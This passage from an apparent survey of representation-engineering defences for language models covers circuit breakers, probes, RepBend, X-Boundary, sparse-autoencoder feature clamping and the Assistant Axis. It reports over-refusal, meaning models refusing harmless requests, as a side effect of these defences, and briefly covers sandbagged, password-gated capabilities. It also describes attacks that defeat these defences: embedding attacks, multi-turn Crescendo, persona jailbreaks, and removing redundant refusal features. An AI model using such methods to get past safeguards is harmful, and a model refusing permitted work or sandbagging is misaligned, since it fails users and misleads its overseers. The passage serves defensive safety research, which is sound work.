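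To test how far the protection spreads, Zou and colleagues divided the harmful examples into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and attacked every model with requests from all six. Protection was strong within the category used for training. In other categories, it depended largely on how similar they were to the training category, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities gave protection that transferred better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the change of category. To cover every attack by covering every harmful output, a developer must therefore still think of the kinds of harm in advance.

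Activation vectors often become much longer when a circuit breaker trips, although no term in the loss rewards length. In one test, Llama-3 read the prefilled opening of a harmful answer. Before it generated any tokens, its activations from layer 10 onward grew and turned away from those of the frozen model. When Zou and colleagues disguised the key word in a similar opening, Mistral's circuit breaker tripped only after the model had begun to write.

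Activations may grow because each layer adds to the residual stream, so the simplest way to turn an activation may be to add a large perpendicular vector rather than remove the original component. For example, adding (−16, 12) to (3, 4) gives (−13, 16). The original component is still present, but the cosine with (3, 4) has fallen to 0.24 and the length has risen from 5 to about 20.6. RMU lengthens activations by design, and rerouting seems to do so as a side effect.

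### Reading harmful states instead of changing them

If harmful states are recognisable, a developer could simply watch for them and stop the model. Zou and colleagues tested this by training probes to distinguish activations on the circuit breaker set from activations on the retain set. If a probe flagged any token during generation, the system stopped and returned a refusal. They set the probes' threshold so that the monitored model refused about as many WildChat requests as the rerouted model did.

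| Average attack success rate in five settings | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence beyond the model's own training | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Rerouting did better on average, but the larger probe came close and beat it in two of the five settings on Mistral. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the attackers did not know about them or try to evade them. But a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its users get a clear refusal where a rerouted model may produce gibberish. Much of the benefit seems to come from checking every token of the answer, which both methods do. A developer can also combine the two methods, since the changes rerouting causes in the activations are easy to detect.

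### Stronger attacks and independent retests

Within weeks, outside researchers found that some of the original figures were too optimistic. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) strengthened the attack on input embeddings and reached a 100% success rate against both released models, up from 15.7% and 9.6% in the original evaluation. An attacker needs access to a model's internals to alter embeddings, so the result matters mainly for models with public weights. Schwinn and Geisler call the threat unrealistically strong for proprietary models and recommend the attack as a sanity check on claims of robustness. The same attack reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers. The result therefore refutes the claim of robustness in embedding space but provides little evidence about attacks that use ordinary text.

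Other retests found a real but smaller benefit. Yousefpour and colleagues ran eight attack benchmarks on Llama-3 and measured an average attack success rate of 34.0% for the original model, 8.0% for the released circuit breaker and 8.6% for one they trained themselves. On Mistral, the rates were 60.6%, 11.7% and 19.2%. The gap between the two Mistral circuit breakers suggests the outcome depends a good deal on the training data and settings.

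*From Detection to Refusal* tested circuit breakers on 100 prompts with optimised strings and found that they kept Llama-3 safe on only 65% of them. The paper's own method, which rescales selected weights without training, reached 99%. Zou and colleagues had found that the same type of attack succeeded against circuit breakers 2.5% of the time. The two tests used different prompts and automatic judges, so the gap between their results does not measure how much the defence has weakened.

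An automatic judge can also count a useless answer as a successful attack, which makes the defence look weaker than it is. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* that one recent attack scores highly against circuit breakers, although the replies often begin to stutter and are mostly unusable.

### Conversations that approach harm gradually

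Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers against Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and leads toward a harmful answer over several turns. They made 20 automated attempts at each of ten harmful goals, and an automatic judge scored 54.2% as successful. The rate was only slightly higher for Llama-3 without circuit breakers.

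To find out why five conversations drew harmful replies from the model, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined its activations. They trained a probe to distinguish the harmful single-turn examples in the circuit breaker set from the harmless ones in the retain set, and it classified unseen single-turn examples with 99.9% accuracy. When the model was given the whole conversation, the probe classified most of each final harmful reply as harmless. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same thing, the activations on the same words shifted toward the harmful examples.

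This is direct evidence against the premise of the method. The model's internal state depended on how it had reached the harmful answer, even when the answer's wording was identical. Rerouting can act only on states that resemble those in its training set, and these states did not.

One remedy is to add harmful conversations to the training set. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Circuit breakers trained with only single-turn examples lowered the success rate of ActorAttack, a multi-turn attack, from 76.0% to 63.0%. With multi-turn examples, the rate fell to 15.5%, but refusals of harmless questions in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, rose from 6.7% to 34.0%.

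Lu and colleagues blame the rise on questions near the boundary, such as one about the harmful effects of a drug. These questions are safe to answer, but their activations lie close to those of harmful ones, so rerouting disrupts both. X-Boundary makes two changes. It adds borderline questions with helpful answers to the retain set, and it adds a third term to the loss:

L_separate = ReLU(cos(h on a refusal, h_frozen on a borderline question and its answer))

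It may seem odd that this term moves refusals when the aim is to separate harmful states from safe ones. Lu and colleagues expect the other two terms to send most harmful states toward refusals, since the retain set contains refusals, and so they treat refusals as stand-ins for harmful states after rerouting. On Llama-3-8B, they found:

| | Original | Circuit breakers with multi-turn examples | X-Boundary |
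|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 58.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Crescendo success | 34.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 6.8% | 23.6% | 8.4% |
| Over-refusal on OKTest | 9.0% | 27.7% | 14.0% |
| Over-refusal on OR-Bench | 8.0% | 36.0% | 8.0% |
| Over-refusal on PHTest | 13.7% | 52.0% | 28.7% |
| MMLU | 68.3% | 67.7% | 67.9% |

X-Boundary removes most of the extra over-refusal without weakening protection on this model. The OR-Bench result overstates the improvement, because X-Boundary's borderline questions came from a larger collection by the makers of OR-Bench. The gains on XSTest and OKTest, whose questions people wrote by hand, are better evidence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new questions alone hardly helped on those two tests, while the separation term lowered over-refusal from 18.0% to 10.4% on XSTest and from 28.3% to 16.7% on OKTest. Protection weakened slightly on that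 model, where ActorAttack's success rate rose from 15.5% to 17.5%.

Lu and colleagues also tried both methods on models that write out their reasoning before answering. On a version of Llama-8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, circuit breakers only lowered compliance with plain harmful requests from 55.4% to 52.8%, while X-Boundary lowered it to 13.3%. The researchers suggested that reasoning models may represent text differently, but did not test that explanation.

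### Whether rerouting finds harm itself

All these methods assume that harmfulness can be located in the activations. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* with a theorem and experiments. The theorem states that, of all edits that remove every trace of whether a text is harmful, the one that distorts the activations least is replacing them all with their overall average, which also erases all other information in them.

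The theorem is false as stated. Suppose an activation has two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and only the first depends on whether the text is harmful. Setting the first number to 0 and keeping the second removes all information about harm with an average squared distortion of 1, while replacing the whole activation with its average, (0, 0), has a distortion of 2. The proof wrongly treats the edited activation as constant once the label is known. Independence from the label means only that the edited activation has the same distribution for both labels. So whether harm can be separated from the rest of the activation in a real model is still an empirical question.

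In the experiments, rerouting did well on the usual measure, attack success rate, which averaged 7.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and 6.6% on Qwen-2.5-7B. However, requests hidden in programming tasks still succeeded 40.0% and 32.0% of the time, respectively. Yang and colleagues also counted abnormal outputs, such as endlessly repeated tokens. These made up 14.5% of responses to plain illegal requests and 100% of responses to requests written in a cipher, the lowest and highest shares.

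The method is meant to produce garbled answers to harmful requests, and these answers do no harm. But a low attack success rate doesn't necessarily show that the model recognized harmful content. No cipher attack succeeded, but if every reply was garbled, the model may have been reacting to the strange format rather than the harmful content. Testing harmless requests in the same cipher would show which one caused the garbling.

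Rerouting may remove a harmful ability or only block access to it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) offers some evidence from a different setting, in which models show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. Grafting, a fixed edit to the activations, recovered 99% of the hidden skill in an ordinary locked model. When the experimenters used rerouting to strengthen the lock, the same edit recovered nothing, more elaborate fixed edits recovered at most 2%, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

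The paper describes the skill as "gated, not destroyed" because rerouting made it much harder to access without removing it, which resembles the evidence on RMU. The claim covers only the edits in that study, and the paper notes that attacks tailored to each input do break circuit breakers.

### Giving harmful states somewhere to go

Several successors to rerouting add what its loss leaves out. RepBend, the method that Yousefpour and colleagues propose, has four terms:

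L = ½ ‖change on safe text‖ − α ‖change on unsafe text‖ − β (similarity among activations on unsafe prompts) + γ (change in next-token probabilities on safe text)

Each change is the difference between the trained model's activations and the original model's. The first two terms serve the same purposes as in rerouting, but RepBend measures the distance from the unsafe states rather than the angle. The last term acts on the model's output to preserve general ability.

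The third term rewards the model for having similar activations on all unsafe prompts, including those followed by refusals. The first term keeps the refusal activations near their original values, so the easiest way to make the whole group similar is to move the harmful activations toward the refusal activations.

Across the eight benchmarks mentioned above, attacks against RepBend succeeded an average of 3.1% of the time on Llama-3 and 3.3% on Mistral, less than half the rate for either version of circuit breakers. The largest gain was against attacks that alter embeddings, which succeeded 3.3% of the time on Llama-3, compared with 41.7% for the circuit breakers that Yousefpour and colleagues trained. They did not use Schwinn and Geisler's stronger version of that attack in the same form, so 3.3% may also be too low. The average ability score fell from 67.1 to 65.9, and compliance with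 harmless prompts written like jailbreaks fell from 92.0% to 89.2%. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings, sometimes produces gibberish, and does not stop a model from relearning harmful content through fine-tuning.

Simko and colleagues see a flaw in RepBend's second term. It rewards distance without limit, so the loss can fall forever and training needs a carefully chosen stopping point. They replace it with a triplet loss, which compares two distances:

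L_harmful = ReLU(distance to the shared average − distance to the original state + margin)

The shared average is the mean of the trained model's own activations on the harmful examples in the current batch, so this prototype moves during training. Suppose a harmful activation is 6 from the average and 5 from its original state, with a margin of 2. The loss is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. If the activation moves to 3 from the average and 7 from its original state, the sum is 3 − 7 + 2 = −2, so the loss is 0 and stops moving the activation. A corresponding term keeps harmless activations near their original values and away from the harmful average.

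Simko and colleagues show that the circuit breaker and RepBend losses are special cases of their own loss. In their analysis, circuit breakers neither group harmful states together nor separate them from harmless ones, while RepBend only groups them. They also train a small attacking network inside the model to generate harmful states hard to tell from harmless ones. With the new loss and the attacking network, the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B fell from 29% to 5%.

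*Training with Honeypots* (2026) raises a more basic objection. The rerouting loss depends only on activations, so a model could learn to shift or disguise its harmful states without becoming much less likely to write harmful text. The paper keeps the loss but adds a direct limit on the probability of harmful replies, so training no longer relies on the reference alone to control the output. It also tries to make the replies an attacker obtains less useful when the defence fails.

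### Restricting a model to set topics

The loss is not specific to harm. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, used it to keep models to an assigned job, such as summarising text, by putting examples of that job in the retain set and examples of other tasks in the circuit breaker set. They could then test the models on kinds of task in neither set, which makes it easier to see how far the effect spreads.

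In one experiment, Mistral-7B was supposed to accept only mathematics and program execution tasks. Circuit breakers rejected 96% of requests for unfamiliar kinds of task, compared with 52% for ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed refusal and 93% for a probe that read activations from all layers. When the permitted tasks were classification and text generation, circuit breakers rejected 79%, fine-tuning 28% and the probe 91%. Circuit breakers outperformed fine-tuning most when the examples of unwanted tasks lacked variety. Fine-tuning did better with varied examples, and it also improved the model's performance on the permitted tasks, which rerouting does not attempt to do.

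Yunis and colleagues offer a possible reason for the wider spread. Fine-tuning changed activations mainly near the end of the prompt, while rerouting changed them throughout. But rerouting was much harder to tune. The best layers and value of α differed between models, more training examples could make the results worse, and a small change in the number of steps could change performance dramatically. They advise starting with fine-tuning or a probe, particularly where varied examples are easy to collect.

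## Clamping interpretable features

Feature clamping edits a model's activations while it runs, whereas RMU and circuit breakers change the model's weights. Unlike those methods, clamping uses a reference that people can interpret, which is a chosen value for a feature that researchers can describe in words, such as mentions of a bridge or refusals of harmful requests. Researchers hoped that editing a feature they understood would have predictable effects.

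### From an activation to features and back

The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a neural network. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, most of which are zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's fixed direction by that feature's value and adds up the results. The SAE learns to make this sum match the original activation. To keep most values at zero, Anthropic's researchers penalized the size of the values during training, as they explain in their online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Top-k SAEs instead keep only the k largest values for each token.

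Let zᵢ be the value of feature i, dᵢ its direction and c the value an operator chooses for it. Clamping takes four steps:

1. Encode the activation h to get the feature values.
2. Replace zᵢ with c and leave the other values alone.
3. Decode the edited list.
4. Add back the reconstruction error, which is the difference between h and the decoder's output for the unedited list.

Suppose an SAE has three features with the directions (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder maps the activation (5.1, 3.8) to the feature values 5, 2 and 0. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4), so the error is (0.1, −0.2). If an operator clamps the third feature to 10, the decoder returns (5, 14), and adding back the error gives (5.1, 13.8).

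The result is the original activation plus 10 times the third direction. The other terms always cancel in this way, so the whole procedure reduces to:

h_new = h + (c − zᵢ) dᵢ

Clamping is therefore activation addition with a strength that depends on the feature's value. On tokens where the feature is inactive, as most features are on nearly all tokens, clamping is the same as adding c dᵢ. But clamping a feature differs from clamping the projection onto its direction. In the example, the projection of (5.1, 3.8) onto the third direction is 3.8, but the third feature is 0 because the SAE attributes that component to the first feature.

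The fourth step matters because SAEs rebuild activations imperfectly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that if one layer's activations were replaced with the output of one of the best SAEs then available, the model would usually predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. With the SAE's error added back, the model behaves normally until someone edits a feature.

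*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) follows the same steps to change a model's output language, except that it adds to the feature values instead of clamping them. It uses a strength of 5 for a Llama model and 100 for a Gemma model, so a strength that is large for one model and SAE may be small for another.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

The best-known demonstration is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that the company put online for 24 hours in 2024. Researchers had found a feature that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it, and they turned the feature up. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It responded to a request for a love story with one about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

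The Golden Gate Claude demonstration showed that the clamped feature affects the model's output, rather than only being active when the topic comes up. It did not test safety, but Anthropic wrote that the same technique could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, crime or deception, and that further research might make models safer this way. The demonstration also suggested a possible drawback, since the model mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. A refusal feature with the same effect would make the model refuse harmless requests.

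### Refusal features in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already gone through extensive safety training. They trained a Top-k SAE with 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at once, on the output of the sixth layer.

To find candidate features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped candidates to a value of 12 on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a dataset of harmless and harmful requests, some of them disguised. Feature 22373 increased refusals most strongly and consistently.

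The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| | Unsteered | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | Safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful Wild Guard requests | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
| Refusals of harmless Wild Guard requests | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest requests | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% | 55.2% |
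| Crescendo attack success, average of five topics | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

The clamp made refusals more common without making them more selective. The gap between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless Wild Guard requests was 52 points without steering, 50 with the clamp at 10 and 28 with the clamp at 12. Against Crescendo, the gradual multi-turn attack, the safety prompt did slightly better on average than either clamp and barely lowered the MMLU score. But the results varied widely by topic. On Molotov cocktails, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time with the safety prompt and 45.5% with the clamp at 12.

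The fall in test scores is harder to explain than the over-refusal. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the general benchmarks, so the drop came from wrong answers to questions the model had previously got right. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics, and the model chose answer C far more often than any other.

As a control, the researchers turned up a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety. Doing so could reduce accuracy even more than turning up the refusal feature, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. This suggests that the damage comes from forcing a feature to a high value, whatever the feature represents.

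The trade-off was somewhat better in a test on Llama-3.1-8B. Clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised refusals from 59.8% to 80.0% on harmful Wild Guard requests and from 3.1% to 11.9% on harmless ones, which widened the gap between the two rates. MMLU accuracy still fell by nine points.

Smaller clamps worked well against one type of attack. O'Brien and colleagues set two refusal features to 4 and tested the model on harmful requests followed by optimised strings of tokens, which they suspected would suppress such features. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only three points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. However, they had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, so the result doesn't show how well the clamp would work against an attacker who knew about it.

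Small clamps did much less against attacks in which another language model rewrites a prompt until it succeeds. Clamping only feature 22373 at 4 lowered the success rate of these attacks from 91.4% to 86.9%. Lowering it to 10.0% took a clamp of 12, which also cut the model's MMLU score by nearly half.

### Social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured effects of steering that the bridge demonstration had not. Researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views and added a fixed multiple of each to the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. For every feature, they gave the steered model two tests of bias and two of knowledge. Adding a fixed multiple is equivalent to clamping wherever the feature is inactive.

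Anthropic varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, a range it called the "sweet spot", accuracy on the knowledge tests changed little for any of the 29 features. Beyond that range, accuracy fell sharply. At a factor of 5, a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test.

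Even within this range, some features had unexpected effects given their labels. As the factor rose from −5 to 5, a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%.

Anthropic's explanation is that researchers label a feature by the text that activates it, and nothing guarantees that turning it up will produce the matching behaviour. Turning up a feature that is active in discussions of bias might make answers more biased, less biased or just more focused on bias. For a 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers assembled ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, in which only one feature per group changed the model's answer to a given prompt.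 They chose the groups for this property, so the study doesn't measure how common the problem is, but it shows that a plausible label isn't enough to choose a feature.

The evaluation covered 29 features out of millions and used only multiple-choice questions. It sampled ten answers to each question, which made the scores noisy. In a small comparison, ordinary prompts changed the political answers about as strongly and as selectively as steering did. This result and the safety prompt's results on Phi-3 Mini make it hard to argue that feature steering was better than prompting.

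### Acting only when a trigger is active

Most of the damage in the refusal experiments came from clamping the feature on every request, including harmless ones. Both 2024 studies therefore proposed conditional steering. Anthropic suggested changing one feature only when another is active:

if z_trigger > θ, set z_target to c; otherwise change nothing

O'Brien and colleagues suggested using the prompt classifiers that many companies already run, with steering reserved for requests about which the classifier is uncertain.

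A rough calculation from their figures shows the appeal of clamping only when a trigger fires. Suppose the trigger fired on 90% of the harmful Wild Guard requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes were unrelated to how the model would respond. With the clamp at 12, the model would refuse about 92% of harmful requests and 9% of harmless ones, compared with 96% and 68% when the clamp is always on. The 92% is probably too high, because a well-disguised request is likely to get past both the trigger and the model's own training.

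If a feature or classifier reliably identifies harmful requests, the case for clamping is also weaker, because the operator can return a standard refusal without changing the activations, as in the probe experiments with circuit breakers. Clamping would be most useful in borderline cases, where the operator wants a more cautious answer without blocking the request.

A simpler form of conditional steering multiplies a feature's value instead of setting it to a constant. Multiplying zero changes nothing, so the edit has an effect only where the feature is already active. It therefore cannot turn on a refusal feature that a disguised request has failed to activate.

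Work in 2026 has made the strength of steering depend on the activation. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edited the weights of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its mathematics, mainly by making it less likely to repeat itself in loops. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit amounts to pushing activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activation. They improved on the edit by training a second vector to set that strength. This supports the general idea of varying the strength of steering with the activation, but they did not test clamping a safety feature when a trigger appears.

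### Features that take over from one another

Clamping a single feature assumes that the behaviour depends on that feature. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds for refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked for SAE features whose removal would make the models comply with 861 harmful requests. They started with features whose directions were close to the refusal direction, then discarded those that made little difference.

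Across all requests, the search left 110 features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Removing them produced harmful answers to 70% of the requests on Llama and 33% on Gemma. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers on Llama and five on Gemma, so the effect did not come from general damage to the models.

Many of these features, 77 on Llama and 1,656 on Gemma, were inactive on the requests for which they seemed to matter. Setting an inactive feature to zero does nothing by itself, but when Prakash and colleagues dropped these features from the list, the number of successful attacks fell from about 600 to 372 on Llama and from about 280 to 103 on Gemma. They concluded that removing the active features causes some of the inactive ones to switch on and preserve the refusal, which researchers call the hydra effect.

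Suppose a model refuses whenever A + B is at least 4, where feature A is normally 5 and feature B is a backup equal to 5 − A, or to 0 if that is negative. B is normally 0, so removing it changes nothing. Removing A raises B to 5, so the model still refuses. Neither feature seems to matter when tested alone, but removing both ends the refusal.

The researchers tested whether the dormant features can cause refusals by clamping them to high values on the start-of-text marker and then asking harmless questions. At the lower values, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at the higher ones it refused to discuss meditation. Llama produced only garbled sentences containing the word "no", which is much weaker evidence.

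Redundancy matters most for clamping a single feature when the aim is to suppress a behavior. Clamping a refusal feature at a high value can still cause refusals, as the Phi-3 Mini results show, because the feature is active and no backup has to replace it. Clamping a deception feature at zero might achieve little if another feature took over, even though the clamped feature would be exactly at its target. Prakash and colleagues studied only refusal, so whether deception has similar backups remains to be tested.

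An operator could look for the features that switch on after a clamp and clamp those too, but each added clamp risks more damage. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped two refusal features instead of one, each to a value of 12, refusals of harmless Wild Guard requests rose from 68.4% to 90.3%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 36.0% to 26.0%, about what guessing would give.

Finding the right features is also difficult. Prakash and colleagues adapted the first step of the Phi-3 Mini search, which selects features active on several tokens of a harmful request. When they removed the features it found, at most 10% of attacks succeeded on Gemma and 7% on Llama. Most features in their own search had descriptions about programming or punctuation, not harm. They also cite earlier work in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A feature used as a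 reference may therefore have no counterpart in another SAE trained on the same model.

### Single neurons as steering vectors

SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed too confusing to interpret, as they often fired on several unrelated subjects. Research in late 2026 has challenged that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job.

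*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tests more directly whether the weak activations matter. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-layer neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

Shone and Dunlap steered open-weight models with the fixed vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, and compared this with trained steering methods, which need either an SAE or labelled examples. They used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. The neurons steered the models about as well as the trained methods did. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

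Looking at a neuron's contribution addresses the weakness that Anthropic found in feature labels. For instance, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name John in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the text that activates it doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, and that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

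Using neurons therefore avoids training an SAE and the reconstruction error it introduces. A neuron normally adds its vector only in the contexts that make it fire. Constant steering adds the vector in every context, so the edit again affects harmless requests. Redundancy also remains a problem, because a model spreads each fact across many neurons.

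## Activation capping along the Assistant Axis

The refusal clamp on Phi-3 Mini pushed the model toward refusing every request, including harmless ones. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues use a broader reference, the character that a chat model normally plays, and edit only the activations that are too far from it.

A model trained on a large body of text can continue a passage in the voice of almost any character. In a second stage, called post-training, developers train it to answer users as one character, the Assistant, which is helpful and declines to do harm. Post-training doesn't remove the other characters. A user can tell the model to play a criminal, and some conversations draw it out of character without anyone intending it. Lu's team wanted to measure how far a model has moved from the Assistant and to limit that movement. They worked with three open-weight models: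 Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### Building the axis

The axis is a difference of means between the model as itself and the model in other roles. The team computed it in six steps:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they drew up 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each.
2. They compiled 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work.
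3. The model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role.
4. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each answer fully took on the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. The team discarded the last group.
5. They averaged the activations over all tokens of a role's remaining answers, keeping full and partial role-play apart. Each average is a role vector, a prototype of the model in that role.
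6. The model answered the same questions as itself, under four neutral system prompts and once without any. The average over these 1,200 answers is the default Assistant activation.

At every layer, the axis is then:

Assistant Axis = default Assistant activation − mean of the role vectors for full role-play

Each role counts equally in the second mean, regardless of how many of its answers passed the judge. A higher projection onto the axis means that an activation is, in this respect, more like the model's usual ones and less like those from role-play.

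### Persona space

Subtraction gives a direction for any two sets of texts, so the axis needs independent support. Some comes from the team's principal component analysis of the role vectors. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which the remainder varies most, and so on. Although each activation has thousands of numbers, four components cover 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

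*The Assistant Axis* calls the space spanned by these components "persona space". In ordinary chats, the components account for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

The first component has characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan at one end and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. The order of the roles along it is similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. The default Assistant activation was not used in this analysis, but it lies only 3% of the way in from the edge of the roles' range on the first component, compared with 27% to 50% on the next nine. The Assistant Axis, which is computed by a subtraction that does use the default Assistant activation, points in a similar direction to the first component, with a cosine above 0.60 at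 every layer and above 0.71 at the middle one.

But both calculations use the same list of roles, and a list with fewer roles like ghost and prophet might have a different main component. The team partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with 240 character traits. The main component again seemed to measure resemblance to the Assistant, with calm and methodical near one end and flippant and mercurial near the other. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the main component for roles didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default activation wasn't at either end. The team therefore recommends the difference of means for other models.

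A partial replication shows that the axis can be computed from less data. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* rebuilt the English axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Its cosine with the published axis was 0.964, about the same as the 0.969 between two independent runs of the smaller procedure. The roles came from the original list, so this doesn't show that a different list would give the same result. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses sparse autoencoders to study personas, builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale and doesn't treat it as the unique direction of the Assistant.

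### The axis before post-training

A similar axis appears in the base version of Gemma, which has had only the first stage of training, although one might expect the axis to come from post-training. The team ran the instruction-tuned Gemma's role-play answers through the base model and repeated the analysis. The role vectors of the two versions had cosines above 0.99, and their first components had a cosine of 0.93. Because both versions processed the same texts, this shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not that it would write such answers itself.

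Steering gives more direct evidence of where the Assistant persona comes from. The researchers took the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so the researchers had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening at each steering strength. Steering toward the Assistant produced more completions with therapists and consultants as speakers, fewer with speakers who had a religious purpose, and more descriptions such as "friendly" and "kind". The Assistant therefore seems to draw on helpful human characters that the model learned from ordinary text, and post-training seems to add other associations, such as being an AI.

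### Steering toward and away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour in the finished models, the researchers gave them 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that they usually play while still calling themselves AI systems. They then asked questions such as "Who are you?" while adding a multiple of the axis at a middle layer. Steering away from the Assistant made all three models more likely to stop identifying as an AI. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

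Qwen tended to take on invented human lives, Gemma usually took on nonhuman characters, and Llama did each about equally often. Under very strong steering, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. The far end of the axis is the average of hundreds of roles, so it doesn't correspond to any one alternative character.

The second test used persona-based jailbreaks, which tell the model to play someone who would comply with a harmful request. The team sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a persona, the models gave harmful answers to the same questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering toward the Assistant made harmful answers significantly less common. The models mostly still engaged with the topic but redirected it. For example,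 Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of the cyberattacks it had suggested without steering. An automatic judge scored the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* found a similar effect with a different persona jailbreak. Across nine languages, steering toward the Assistant lowered the share of clear, useful answers to harmful requests from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to 57.7%. Steering along the axis therefore has some effect on persona jailbreaks beyond the original test set.

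### Drift within a conversation

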